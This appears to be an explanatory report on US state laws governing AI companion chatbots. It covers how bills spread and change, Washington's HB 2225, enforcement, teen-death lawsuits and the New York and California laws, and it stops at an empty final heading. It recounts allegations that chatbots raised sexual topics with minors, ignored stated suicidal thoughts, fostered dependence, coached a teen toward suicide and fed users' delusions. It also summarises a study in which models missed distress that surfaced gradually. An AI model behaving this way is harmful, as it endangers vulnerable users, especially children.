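# How state bills on AI companion chatbots spread, change and fail in the United States

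## Companion chatbots, model bills and the path of a state bill

A companion chatbot is an AI system that simulates an ongoing, human-like relationship with a user, who may treat it as a friend, romantic partner or confidant. State legislatures in the United States took up the subject in earnest in 2025. Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states for 2026 in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. By 1 September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots. Much of the wording recurs from state to state because legislators borrow from existing laws elsewhere and from drafts that advocacy groups circulate or companies support.

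### What counts as a companion chatbot

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a bulletin from a firm that tracks state legislation, lists the features that the laws use to define companion chatbots: natural conversation, memory of earlier sessions and of the user's preferences, and a continuing discussion of the user's personal life. Several states also consider whether the system asks personal or emotional questions unprompted. A bot that talks with a teenager every evening, remembers yesterday's quarrel at school and asks how it ended would count as a companion chatbot under these definitions. Meta AI offers such chatbots, which act as assistants, friends or romantic partners, according to *State Spotlight*, a series on state rules from the law firm Knobbe Martens.

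Most of the laws exempt customer service bots, such as one an airline uses to trace lost suitcases. Washington's law, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service, technical help or internal work, so long as the bot does not sustain a relationship over several interactions and produce output likely to stir the user's emotions. The exemption is harder to apply when a support bot also chats about other things, because many bills do not settle whether the exemption depends on the bot's main purpose, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

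General assistants are harder to classify. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an all-purpose tool for writing, coding and looking things up, but some people talk to it about their loneliness or their marriage. Washington's definition depends on whether a system gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", regardless of how its maker advertises it. *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hunton, lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions, but the clause in the statute covers only stand-alone devices that work as a speaker and voice command interface. An assistant on a phone or a website that remembers past conversations plausibly falls under the law. Other states define companion chatbots differently, and some exempt virtual assistants by name.

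The legal duties fall on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to the public. Eichen and Leong (2026) stress in *Chatbot laws* that this is true no matter whose language model the chatbot uses. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model is the app's operator and has to comply.

Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve states require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring them to help. By then, all of these states except New York and Rhode Island had also added rules for minors, such as blocks on sexual content and on tactics that foster emotional dependence.

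### Model bills, templates and diffusion

A model bill is written for legislators in many states to introduce, with local changes such as the name of the enforcing agency. A template is any text that later bills copy, whether a model bill, an enacted law or a pending bill. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) judged that most of the companion chatbot laws of 2026 build on the two that California and New York enacted in 2025. Those two laws are templates but not model bills, because their sponsors wrote them for their own states.

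Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choices affect those of other governments. The law firm Fisher Phillips in effect forecast diffusion in *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, which advised employers outside Washington to watch that state's new law because Washington often prompts copycat legislation. Similar laws do not prove diffusion, though, because two legislatures can react separately to the same news story or take the same text from a third party without looking at each other.

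Later adopters also change the provisions they borrow, which researchers call reinvention. New York's 2025 law requires a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine. Washington kept the three-hour interval for adults but shortened it to one hour for minors. Sometimes states change very little. WashU Law's list of AI statutes includes Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and Nebraska's Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act, which both take effect on 1 July 2027. Researchers measure this kind of shared wording, called text reuse, when they try to trace where a bill came from.

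### One bill's path through the Washington legislature

Washington's HB 2225 followed the usual route and came close to several of the deadlines by which a bill must advance or fail. The dates below come from FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*.

Representative Lisa Callan, a Democrat, filed the bill on 31 December 2025, shortly before the session, at the request of Governor Bob Ferguson. On 12 January 2026 the House gave it a first reading, a formality, and referred it to the Committee on Technology, Economic Development, and Veterans, which held a public hearing two days later. The committee was free to do nothing more with the bill, but on 23 January the majority recommended a rewritten version (a "substitute") over the objections of some members. The bill then went to the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches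 the floor, and stayed there until 13 February.

By then the crossover deadline, when a bill must have passed its first chamber to advance, was four days off. Washington's legislature calls it the house of origin floor cutoff. WRPA (2026), an association that follows the legislature for its members, listed three February cutoffs in its calendar: the 4th for policy committees, the 9th for fiscal committees, and 5 p.m. on the 17th for the full chamber. A bill that misses one is usually dead for the session, according to the Washington State Developmental Disabilities Council's *What is the Legislative Cutoff Calendar* (2026). The House took up HB 2225 on the 17th. Members adopted a further rewrite by Callan, accepted one of three amendments from Representative Barnard, and passed the bill 69 to 28. Many other bills died that day, including priorities on homelessness, child welfare and gun safety,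 as Goldstein-Street (2026) reported in *More bills falter as time dwindles for Washington Legislature*.

The second chamber repeats the whole procedure in less time. A Senate committee approved the bill on 20 February, five days before its cutoff, and the full Senate passed it 43 to 5 on 6 March, again on the last permitted day. Because the Senate had amended the bill, the two chambers had to agree on one version before it could go to the governor.

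Legislatures have two main ways to reconcile the two chambers' versions of a bill. The simpler is concurrence, in which the first chamber votes to accept the second chamber's changes. If it refuses, the chambers can appoint a conference committee, where members of both negotiate a single text that each chamber must then approve. The University of Washington's *Legislative Process and Terms* notes that budget bills often go to conference. The House concurred with the Senate's changes to HB 2225 on 11 March, 74 to 21, with one day of the session left.

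The bill reached Ferguson on 12 March. He had 20 days to sign or veto it, and according to LexBlog it would have become law without his signature if he did neither. He signed it on 24 March. Governors elsewhere have rejected bills, as Katie Hobbs did with Arizona's HB 2311 in June. New laws in Washington typically take effect 90 days after the session ends, but HB 2225 takes effect on 1 January 2027, which gives operators about nine months to prepare.

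### Companion bills, vehicles and second years

A companion bill is a matching bill in the other chamber, which lets both chambers work on the same policy at once; the term is unrelated to companion chatbots. HB 2225's companion was SB 5984, sponsored by Senator Lisa Wellman. According to PRIA's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, the Senate passed SB 5984 by 38 to 11 on 12 February, five days before the House passed its own version. A House committee also approved SB 5984, but the bill went no further and returned to the Senate Rules Committee on the last day of the session. Wellman lost little, since she had meanwhile written the amendment that the Senate added to HB 2225. Counts of failed bills can be misleading in such cases. Gluck and Fryc's tracker lists SB 5984 under inactive legislation, although its policy is now law.

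A vehicle is a bill into which legislators insert the text of another bill so that the inserted text can pass. Nebraska legislators attached their chatbot bill, LB 1185, to LB 525, a bill on agricultural data privacy. The single-chamber legislature approved the package 49 to 0 on 10 April 2026 (AI Law Wiki, *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*, 2026). The wiki lists the law under LB 1185 and WashU Law lists it under LB 525, so a search for either number alone can miss it. Budgets also make good vehicles because a state has to pass one. New York put chatbot provisions into S 9008C, part of its budget for fiscal year 2027.

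When a session ends, unfinished bills either die or carry over to the next one. Washington's legislature works in two-year cycles, and Washington Senate Republicans' *How the Sausage is Made* (2026) explains that a bill that fails in the first year can start the process again in the second. California, Georgia, Hawaii, Iowa, Nebraska and New York also carry bills over from the odd year to the even one. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho and Oregon do not, so sponsors there must file again each year. Because Michigan allows carryover, its SB 760, numbered in 2025, could still be pending in November 2026. In nearly every carryover state, the current cycle closes around the end of 2026, and any proposal that has not passed by then needs a new bill in 2027. New Jersey is an exception because its cycle starts in even years.

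### Who can take an operator to court

Most chatbot bills leave enforcement to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who can sue an operator on the public's behalf. New York's 2025 law does this and sets civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which help fund suicide prevention, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. This design is weak because the law goes unenforced unless the attorney general has the staff and the will to bring a case.

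A private right of action lets individuals sue as well. California's SB 243 gives one to users harmed by a violation, who can seek at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). The harm a chatbot does is hard to put a dollar value on, so without the fixed minimum many lawsuits would cost more than users could recover.

Washington's law also has a private right of action, though the phrase appears nowhere in the text. Section 6 declares any violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's consumer protection act, which allows both the attorney general and injured people to sue. That act sets no fixed sum per violation, unlike Oregon's chatbot law, and it compensates injury to business or property, which fits a wasted subscription fee much better than a child's distress. A private right of action can therefore be worth much more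 in one state than in another.

### The enacted laws

The table lists the laws roughly in the order they were signed. A date given only as a month or a range shows when the law was added to published lists of enacted statutes.

| State | Bill | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | S 3008C | 9 May 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| California | SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
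| Washington | HB 2225 | 24 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | 31 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Idaho | S 1297 | Week before 6 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | 17 April 2026 | 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | By June 2026 | 2027 |
| Georgia | SB 540 | By June 2026 | 2027 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | By June 2026 | 2027 |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | By June 2026 | 2027 |
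| Connecticut | SB 5 | 2 June 2026 | October 2026 or 2027 (disputed) |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | June or July 2026 | By 1 September 2026 |
| California (second law) | SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| New York (second law) | S 9051B | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Connecticut's date is uncertain because Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) gives 1 October 2026, while Tobey and colleagues list it among the states whose laws take effect in 2027. The act also covers social media, and its parts may well take effect on different days. For California's second law, the table gives the state's default date for new statutes, but individual duties can begin later.

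Both laws from autumn 2026 came from states that already had a companion chatbot law, and both go further than the first round. California's new law limits how long minors can talk to a chatbot and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). It also requires independent audits. New York's new law bans a dozen "unsafe" features in chatbots that interact with children, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

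Published totals vary with what each source includes. MultiState's June bulletin gives a total of twelve states but names eleven. Eichen and Leong also counted eleven that month, before Hawaii's governor had signed that state's bill. Brennen counted fourteen laws for the first half of 2026 by including "similar" ones.

Three states enacted narrower chatbot laws in 2025, none of which depends on an ongoing relationship between user and bot:

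- Utah's HB 452 covers mental health chatbots. It requires disclosure that the user is talking to an AI and restricts advertising.
- Maine's LD 1727 is a disclosure rule. Companies that use chatbots with consumers have to make clear that the chatbot is not a human.
- New Hampshire's HB 143 works through the law on child endangerment. As ABA Journal's *State Regulation* explains, a violation occurs when a chatbot encourages a child towards sexually explicit conduct, illegal drugs or alcohol, self-harm or violence. It took effect in January 2026.

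## How teenage deaths and lawsuits put chatbots on state agendas

New York enacted the first companion chatbot law in May 2025, about seven months after a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the maker of an app that her 14-year-old son had used until his death. Legislators and reporters often cite her case and others like it to explain the bills. Much of what the public knows about these deaths comes from the families' legal complaints, and no court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of the three best-known deaths.

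### Three deaths

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app's chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities or people whom users invent. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised his mother's account in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones* and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of them. He quit the basketball team and spent more time alone in his room. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. That October, Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Google had employed the founders before they started the company and hired them back in August 2024 as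 part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, who also used Character.AI, died by suicide in November 2023, three months before Sewell. Chat logs from her phone showed that bots raised sexual subjects unprompted and that she at first asked them to stop, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). She later confided in another bot about severe mental health problems. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, says the bot did nothing when Juliana told it she was having suicidal thoughts. Juliana's family also sued.

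Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT cut Adam off from his family and became his suicide coach. Their lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). A law that covers only apps sold as companions would not cover ChatGPT, so the case bears on how legislators define companion chatbots.

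### The speech ruling and the settlements

Character Technologies and its co-defendants asked the Florida court to dismiss Garcia's suit, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred her claims and that product liability law did not apply because the app was not a product. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible legal claim, so she did not rule that the app had harmed Sewell.

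In the speech ruling, Judge Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", and she faulted the defendants for failing to explain why it should be. Courthouse News quoted that passage but overstated it, reporting her as saying that large language models are not speech. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the heading of that part of the order includes the qualifier "at this stage". Conway also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, according to an Associated Press report on MTSU's First Amendment site, so the defence had another way to raise the issue later. Sponsors of chatbot bills could take some comfort from the ruling, but one trial judge's provisional view does not bind other courts.

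In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Montoyas were among the families who settled. The parties had reached "a mediated settlement in principle", according to the Florida filing, which Dawn quotes. They did not disclose the terms, and the agreements still needed court approval. A jury will probably never hear the allegations against Character.AI in these five cases.

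Raine's case is ongoing. A San Francisco judge joined it with twelve other suits against OpenAI on 30 January 2026 so that one court could handle their common questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

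National totals depend on the date and on who is counting. The Future of Privacy Forum counted 13 cases in March 2026, most of them brought by parents of minors who had harmed themselves or tried to. NPR found at least 75 in September, in state and federal courts. The March count was too low, since the San Francisco group alone had 13 suits by then and the five Character.AI cases were separate, so the real increase was smaller than these figures suggest. NPR's total also includes adults such as Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida whose family sued Google in March 2026 over his conversations with its Gemini chatbot. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

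### State and federal authorities

State attorneys general began pressing the companies while the first bills were moving through legislatures. In the summer of 2025, their national association wrote to technology companies, promising to protect children from "predatory artificial intelligence products", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). In December, 42 attorneys general urged more than a dozen companies to adopt stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions.

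In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over chatbot harm. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies* (2026), Attorney General Russell Coleman, a Republican, alleges that Character.AI encourages suicide, exposes minors to sexual content, and lacks parental controls and effective age verification. The company had stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025, but Coleman alleges that a child can still get in by typing a false birth date.

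Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, and in September he asked the court to restrict the company's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that these eight complaints share large identical passages and the same counsel, so copying is common in the lawsuits as well as in the bills. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, but they also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Xinhua's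 *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

Only three of these ten states (Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska) have companion chatbot laws, and none takes effect before 2027. The attorneys general instead relied largely on general consumer protection and privacy statutes. A state can evidently act against a chatbot company without passing a chatbot bill, but it has to fit the harm into laws written for other purposes.

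### Complaints and clauses

The Future of Privacy Forum argues that lawsuits are shaping the legislative agenda, because many provisions address complaints that recur across the cases. The table pairs three allegations with matching provisions. The Colorado wording comes from the Denver Gazette's *As parents claim some AI chatbots encourage teen suicide*, and the other provisions from the Forum's March survey.

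| Allegation | In a complaint | In the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Garcia: Sewell formed a relationship with a chatbot that drew him away from his family | Colorado HB 1263: "reasonable measures" against statements that "simulate emotional dependence"; no points or rewards that encourage minors to keep using the service |
| Missing crisis response | Garcia: the app did not respond adequately when Sewell spoke of self-harm | Almost every bill advancing in 2026: a way to detect signs of self-harm and respond to them |
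| No age checks | Kentucky: the app has no effective age verification | Georgia SB 540 and South Dakota SB 168: age verification |

The match is weakest on age. None of the 2025 chatbot laws set up a robust age verification system, and few of the bills advancing in March 2026 would.

Crisis protocols are nearly universal, but they cover less than the complaints do. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, point out that the duties in California and New York apply only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. With three mental health support workers, they wrote scenarios in which a user reveals five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse while asking for help with everyday tasks. The same five signs appeared either in one message or spread over the conversation. Four of the six models tested met the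 support workers' standard in 26 to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3 to 6% when they were spread out. The other two, both Claude models, met it in 59 to 87% of the spread-out conversations. Because the scenarios were scripted, the results are weak evidence of how often real users' distress goes unnoticed. They do suggest that an operator could comply with the law and still miss a teenager whose distress emerges gradually.

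Lawyers and bill sponsors can draw on the same material, so similarities between complaints and bill clauses do not prove that legislators took their ideas from the lawsuits. Kentucky's complaint, for instance, cites an April 2025 risk assessment of Character.AI by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that also works on chatbot legislation.

### From the family to the statehouse

Parents take these cases to lawmakers themselves. Garcia testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 and attached her amended complaint and the company's motion to dismiss to her written statement (Garcia, 2025). *US states narrowing AI regulatory efforts with chatbots in crosshairs* (Miller, 2025) describes bereaved parents speaking to lawmakers across the country.

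A few organisations support many of these families. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a law firm, represented the plaintiffs in all five cases that settled in January. The Tech Justice Law Project, a legal nonprofit, was co-counsel for Garcia and worked with the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, as the center's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* shows. Lawyers who have read thousands of pages of chat logs know which safeguards were missing, and some testify on bills.

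Colorado shows how seeking a law can go wrong for a bereaved family. After Juliana's death, Montoya contacted state lawmakers, wanting to help design a law that would make chatbots safer for minors. In early 2026 Representative Sean Camacho, a Denver Democrat, introduced HB 1263 with sponsors from both parties. CDO Magazine's *Colorado Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Regulate AI Chatbots and Protect Children* (2026) reports him saying that constituents had raised concerns, including reports that chatbots had "sexually groomed" children who later harmed themselves. That description fits Juliana's case, though the article does not name her. Camacho also told KUNC (2026) that the sponsors had worked with technology companies to write a bill the companies could reasonably implement, and that it included parts of laws from California, Maine and New York.

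The Denver Gazette removed Juliana from an article on the bill after Montoya made clear that she strongly opposed it. On 5 May Montoya testified against HB 1263 before a Senate committee, as did Mothers Against Media Addiction, the National Parents Union and a lawyer from the Social Media Victims Law Center, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for HB26-1263* (2026). Supporters included the state's parent-teacher association and a coalition against sexual assault. The committee approved the bill 5 to 0.

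Montoya's main objection was that the bill required some protections only where they were "technically feasible", which she argued let companies decide for themselves whether they had to comply. When the bill reached the full Senate on 11 May, Kyle Mullica, the Democrat who represents her district, spoke about Juliana's death and won an amendment that requires chatbots to shut down sexually explicit conversations. Another amendment, on the "technically feasible" wording, failed. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 11, and Montoya asked the governor to veto it, according to the Miami Herald's *Colorado Senate approves bill regulating AI chatbots* (2026), but it became law.

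Legislators often name a statute after a victim, as New Jersey did with Megan's Law on sex offenders in 1994. Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska chose generic titles for their chatbot laws. Colorado's is the Chatbot Safety Act, and naming it after Juliana would have been hard to defend while her mother was asking for a veto. Juliana's death helped win attention and one amendment in Colorado, but her mother had no control over the text.

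### What the dates allow

Political scientists use the term focusing event for a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such events rarely put a subject on the agenda by themselves, and that they matter more when they confirm an existing worry or when several similar events accumulate. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), added that the public and policymakers have to learn of the event at about the same time. He also found that an event has more effect on policy where organised advocates or experts are ready to use it.

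By Birkland's definition, the deaths were not focusing events when they happened. Juliana died in November 2023 and Sewell in February 2024, yet no state enacted a companion chatbot law in 2024. Garcia's lawsuit that October made Sewell's death a national story, and it could have influenced Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced California's SB 243 in January 2025. Raine's parents sued in August 2025, after New York had enacted its law and when SB 243 was already far along. At most, their suit helped SB 243 through its last weeks before the governor signed it in October.

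The larger wave of 2026 came after both lawsuits, the Senate hearing and the federal inquiry, so its timing fits the focusing-event explanation well. The state suits came too late to have started the wave. The sponsor of Washington's HB 2225 filed the bill eight days before Kentucky sued, and most of the year's laws had passed before the eight states sued OpenAI.

The failure of broader AI bills also gave legislators a reason to turn to chatbots. In 2025 they introduced more than 210 bills on private companies' use of AI and enacted fewer than a tenth, Miller reported. Broad bills on "high-risk" systems failed in Connecticut and Virginia, while narrow bills fared better. Michelle Maldonado, a Virginia delegate whose broad bill the governor had vetoed, planned to work on chatbot transparency next. The lawsuits gave lawmakers like her a specific harm to address when they wanted to write narrower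 bills. It is hard to say how many chatbot bills they would have written without the lawsuits, since both pressures came in the same year.

Local tragedies are a poor predictor of which states pass laws. The five settled cases came from Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas, but only New York and Colorado are among the twelve states with companion chatbot laws. Florida, where Sewell lived, has no such law. Texas has none either, but its legislature held no regular session in 2026. Idaho, Nebraska and Rhode Island have laws without a settled case of their own. The deaths also do not explain the wording of the bills. Camacho had a Colorado family's story to work from, but he took parts of his bill from three other states.

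## The New York and California laws that other states copied

New York's S 3008C and California's SB 243, the two companion chatbot laws of 2025, both require disclosure and a crisis protocol, but they differ in which products they cover, what operators must do for children and who can sue. Each state passed a much stricter law in autumn 2026, so legislators drafting bills for 2027 can borrow from four laws.

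### Two definitions and two products

New York's 2025 law defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions, asking emotional questions that the user did not invite, and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. The three conditions are joined by "and", so a product that meets only two falls outside the law. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

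California's SB 243 covers a system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) calls this definition slightly broader than New York's because California's does not mention memory or unprompted questions, but the difference is large for some products.

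Replika, an app marketed as a source of friendship or romance, easily meets California's test. Users design its personality, and apps of this kind can message them first. If some of those messages ask about the user's feelings, Replika also meets all of New York's conditions, and none of that law's exemptions apply.

New York's 2025 law probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, so it probably would not have applied in Adam Raine's case. ChatGPT can remember earlier chats and will discuss a failing marriage for weeks, but it is less clear that it asks unprompted emotional questions. Even if it does, New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. California's exemption depends on actual use. It covers bots used only for customer service, internal research or business operations, and people use ChatGPT for far more than that. In *SB 1119* (2026),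 an analysis of a later bill, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots. TechNet, a technology trade association, also thought that SB 243's definition covers general-purpose systems, and objected to a later bill partly for that reason.

### The clauses side by side

| Clause | New York S 3008C | California SB 243 |
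|---|---|---|
| Exemptions | Customer service bots; tools for efficiency, research or technical help; internal business tools | Bots used only for customer service or internal work; video game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex; stand-alone voice devices |
| Reminders | All users: at the start of an interaction (at most once a day) and every three hours | A notice wherever a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human; known minors also get a reminder every three hours to take a break |
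| Crisis protocol | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm; referral to a crisis service | Prevention of suicide and self-harm content; referral to a crisis service; publication of the protocol online |
| Duties to minors | None | Reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and against urging a minor into sexual conduct |
| Reporting | None | Yearly reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from 1 July 2027 |
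| Enforcement | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day | Injured users: actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The two laws have similar crisis clauses, but New York's covers only what the user writes. California's also covers what the chatbot writes, so an operator needs a way to stop the bot from producing suicide content even when the user has shown no sign of distress. California's law, SB 243, requires operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicidal thoughts but doesn't define the phrase. The Future of Privacy Forum says that detection may require operators to analyse and keep sensitive conversations, which could conflict with their duties under privacy law.

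California's SB 243 imposes duties to minors only when an operator "knows" a user is a minor. This knowledge standard on its face favours operators that never ask users' ages. Another California statute, AB 1043, will fix part of this weakness. From 2027, parents can set an age bracket on a child's device, and app developers must treat that signal as the main evidence of the user's age. A state that copies SB 243 without a law like AB 1043 gets much weaker protection for minors.

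### New York's route through the budget

New York's rules are Part U of the budget bill S 3008C. They closely follow the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), a stand-alone bill that Assembly member Clyde Vanel introduced on 13 March 2025. The two texts share an article number, five section headings and the three-hour interval. The title of Vanel's bill has a blank where a part letter would go ("Part __"), so he or his drafters probably had the budget in mind from the start.

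Legislators narrowed Vanel's text before it passed. The original definition covered systems that simulate "social human interaction" by, among other things, asking questions and giving advice, and it exempted only customer service. The enacted version requires a sustained relationship and also exempts productivity tools and internal business tools. Vanel's version would have required operators to have a protocol for users who threatened to harm other people physically or financially, but the final law covers only suicide and self-harm. Vanel's version would also have let injured people sue, while the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

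Vanel's reminder also had fixed wording, in capital letters, telling users that the companion was a computer program "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted law requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human. Morrison Foerster nevertheless describes the New York notice as if it still required the emotion wording. A drafter in another state who relied on that summary would copy a clause that New York never enacted.

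Governor Kathy Hochul signed the companion chatbot rules as part of the state budget, Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails* reported. The rules were Part U of S 3008C, and opponents could not defeat them on the floor without voting against everything else in the bill. The budget vote therefore shows little about how much support the rules had on their own.

### How SB 243 lost its audits

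SB 243 went through committees and floor votes in both chambers. Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, appeared at a press conference with the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, and testified for it at several hearings, according to the California State Senate. The Senate passed the bill 28 to 5 on 3 June 2025.

The bill that reached the Assembly was stricter than the eventual law. The California Legislature's July analysis, *SB 243*, describes a requirement that operators take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, the pattern that makes slot machines hard to leave. Operators would also have had to undergo regular independent audits, publish a summary of the results and report how often a chatbot itself raised suicide with a user. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch and Common Sense Media supported the bill at this stage,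 and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it.

The 4 September text was much weaker. According to the California Legislature's final Senate analysis, the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow the requirements". They removed the audits and the ban on unpredictable rewards, reduced the reporting duty, and added exemptions for certain products. The late amendments led some supporters to withdraw, according to an Assembly floor analysis.

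The Assembly passed the weaker bill 59 to 1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 33 to 3 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October, and OpenAI praised the decision, as The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI* reported. TechNet later wrote that legislators had dropped the audits after the industry showed them the compliance burden and the risk of exposing proprietary information. By 2026 TechNet was asking legislators to align new proposals with SB 243, although it had opposed the July version of the bill.

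### The veto of AB 1064

Common Sense Media also sponsored a stricter bill, AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or having sexually explicit exchanges with a child. The legislature passed it with support from both parties, but Newsom vetoed it when he signed SB 243.

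Newsom objected that AB 1064 could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. SB 243 mostly requires procedures that an operator can adopt and document, while AB 1064 set a strict test for the chatbot itself. Because a language model generates each reply anew, no developer can completely rule out a harmful one, and a cautious company might well have barred minors. That result would have been tolerable to the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, whose *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* argued that using AI for companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18.

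In the veto message, Newsom also promised to work with legislators on a bill for 2026 that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI safely.

### The ballot measure that never reached voters

California lets citizens put a proposed statute directly to voters if they collect enough signatures. Common Sense Media and OpenAI each prepared a measure on children and AI, then merged them in January 2026. The joint measure covered age checks, risk assessments, content restrictions, privacy, audits and enforcement. The partnership was odd because OpenAI was facing the Raine family's lawsuit and Common Sense Media had just campaigned for a bill that could have barred teenagers from ChatGPT.

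Other child safety groups criticized the measure's content and the decision to put it to voters. An open letter of 18 March was titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, an advocacy group, found "numerous loopholes" in the measure and serious limits on enforcement. California's legislature generally cannot amend a voter-approved statute unless the statute allows it or voters agree again, so any loophole could have lasted for years.

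Common Sense Media and OpenAI had paused the effort by 21 April, although their ballot committee remained open, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). The framework survived because the legislators behind SB 1119 and AB 2023 set out to build on it.

### Adam's Law and its compromises

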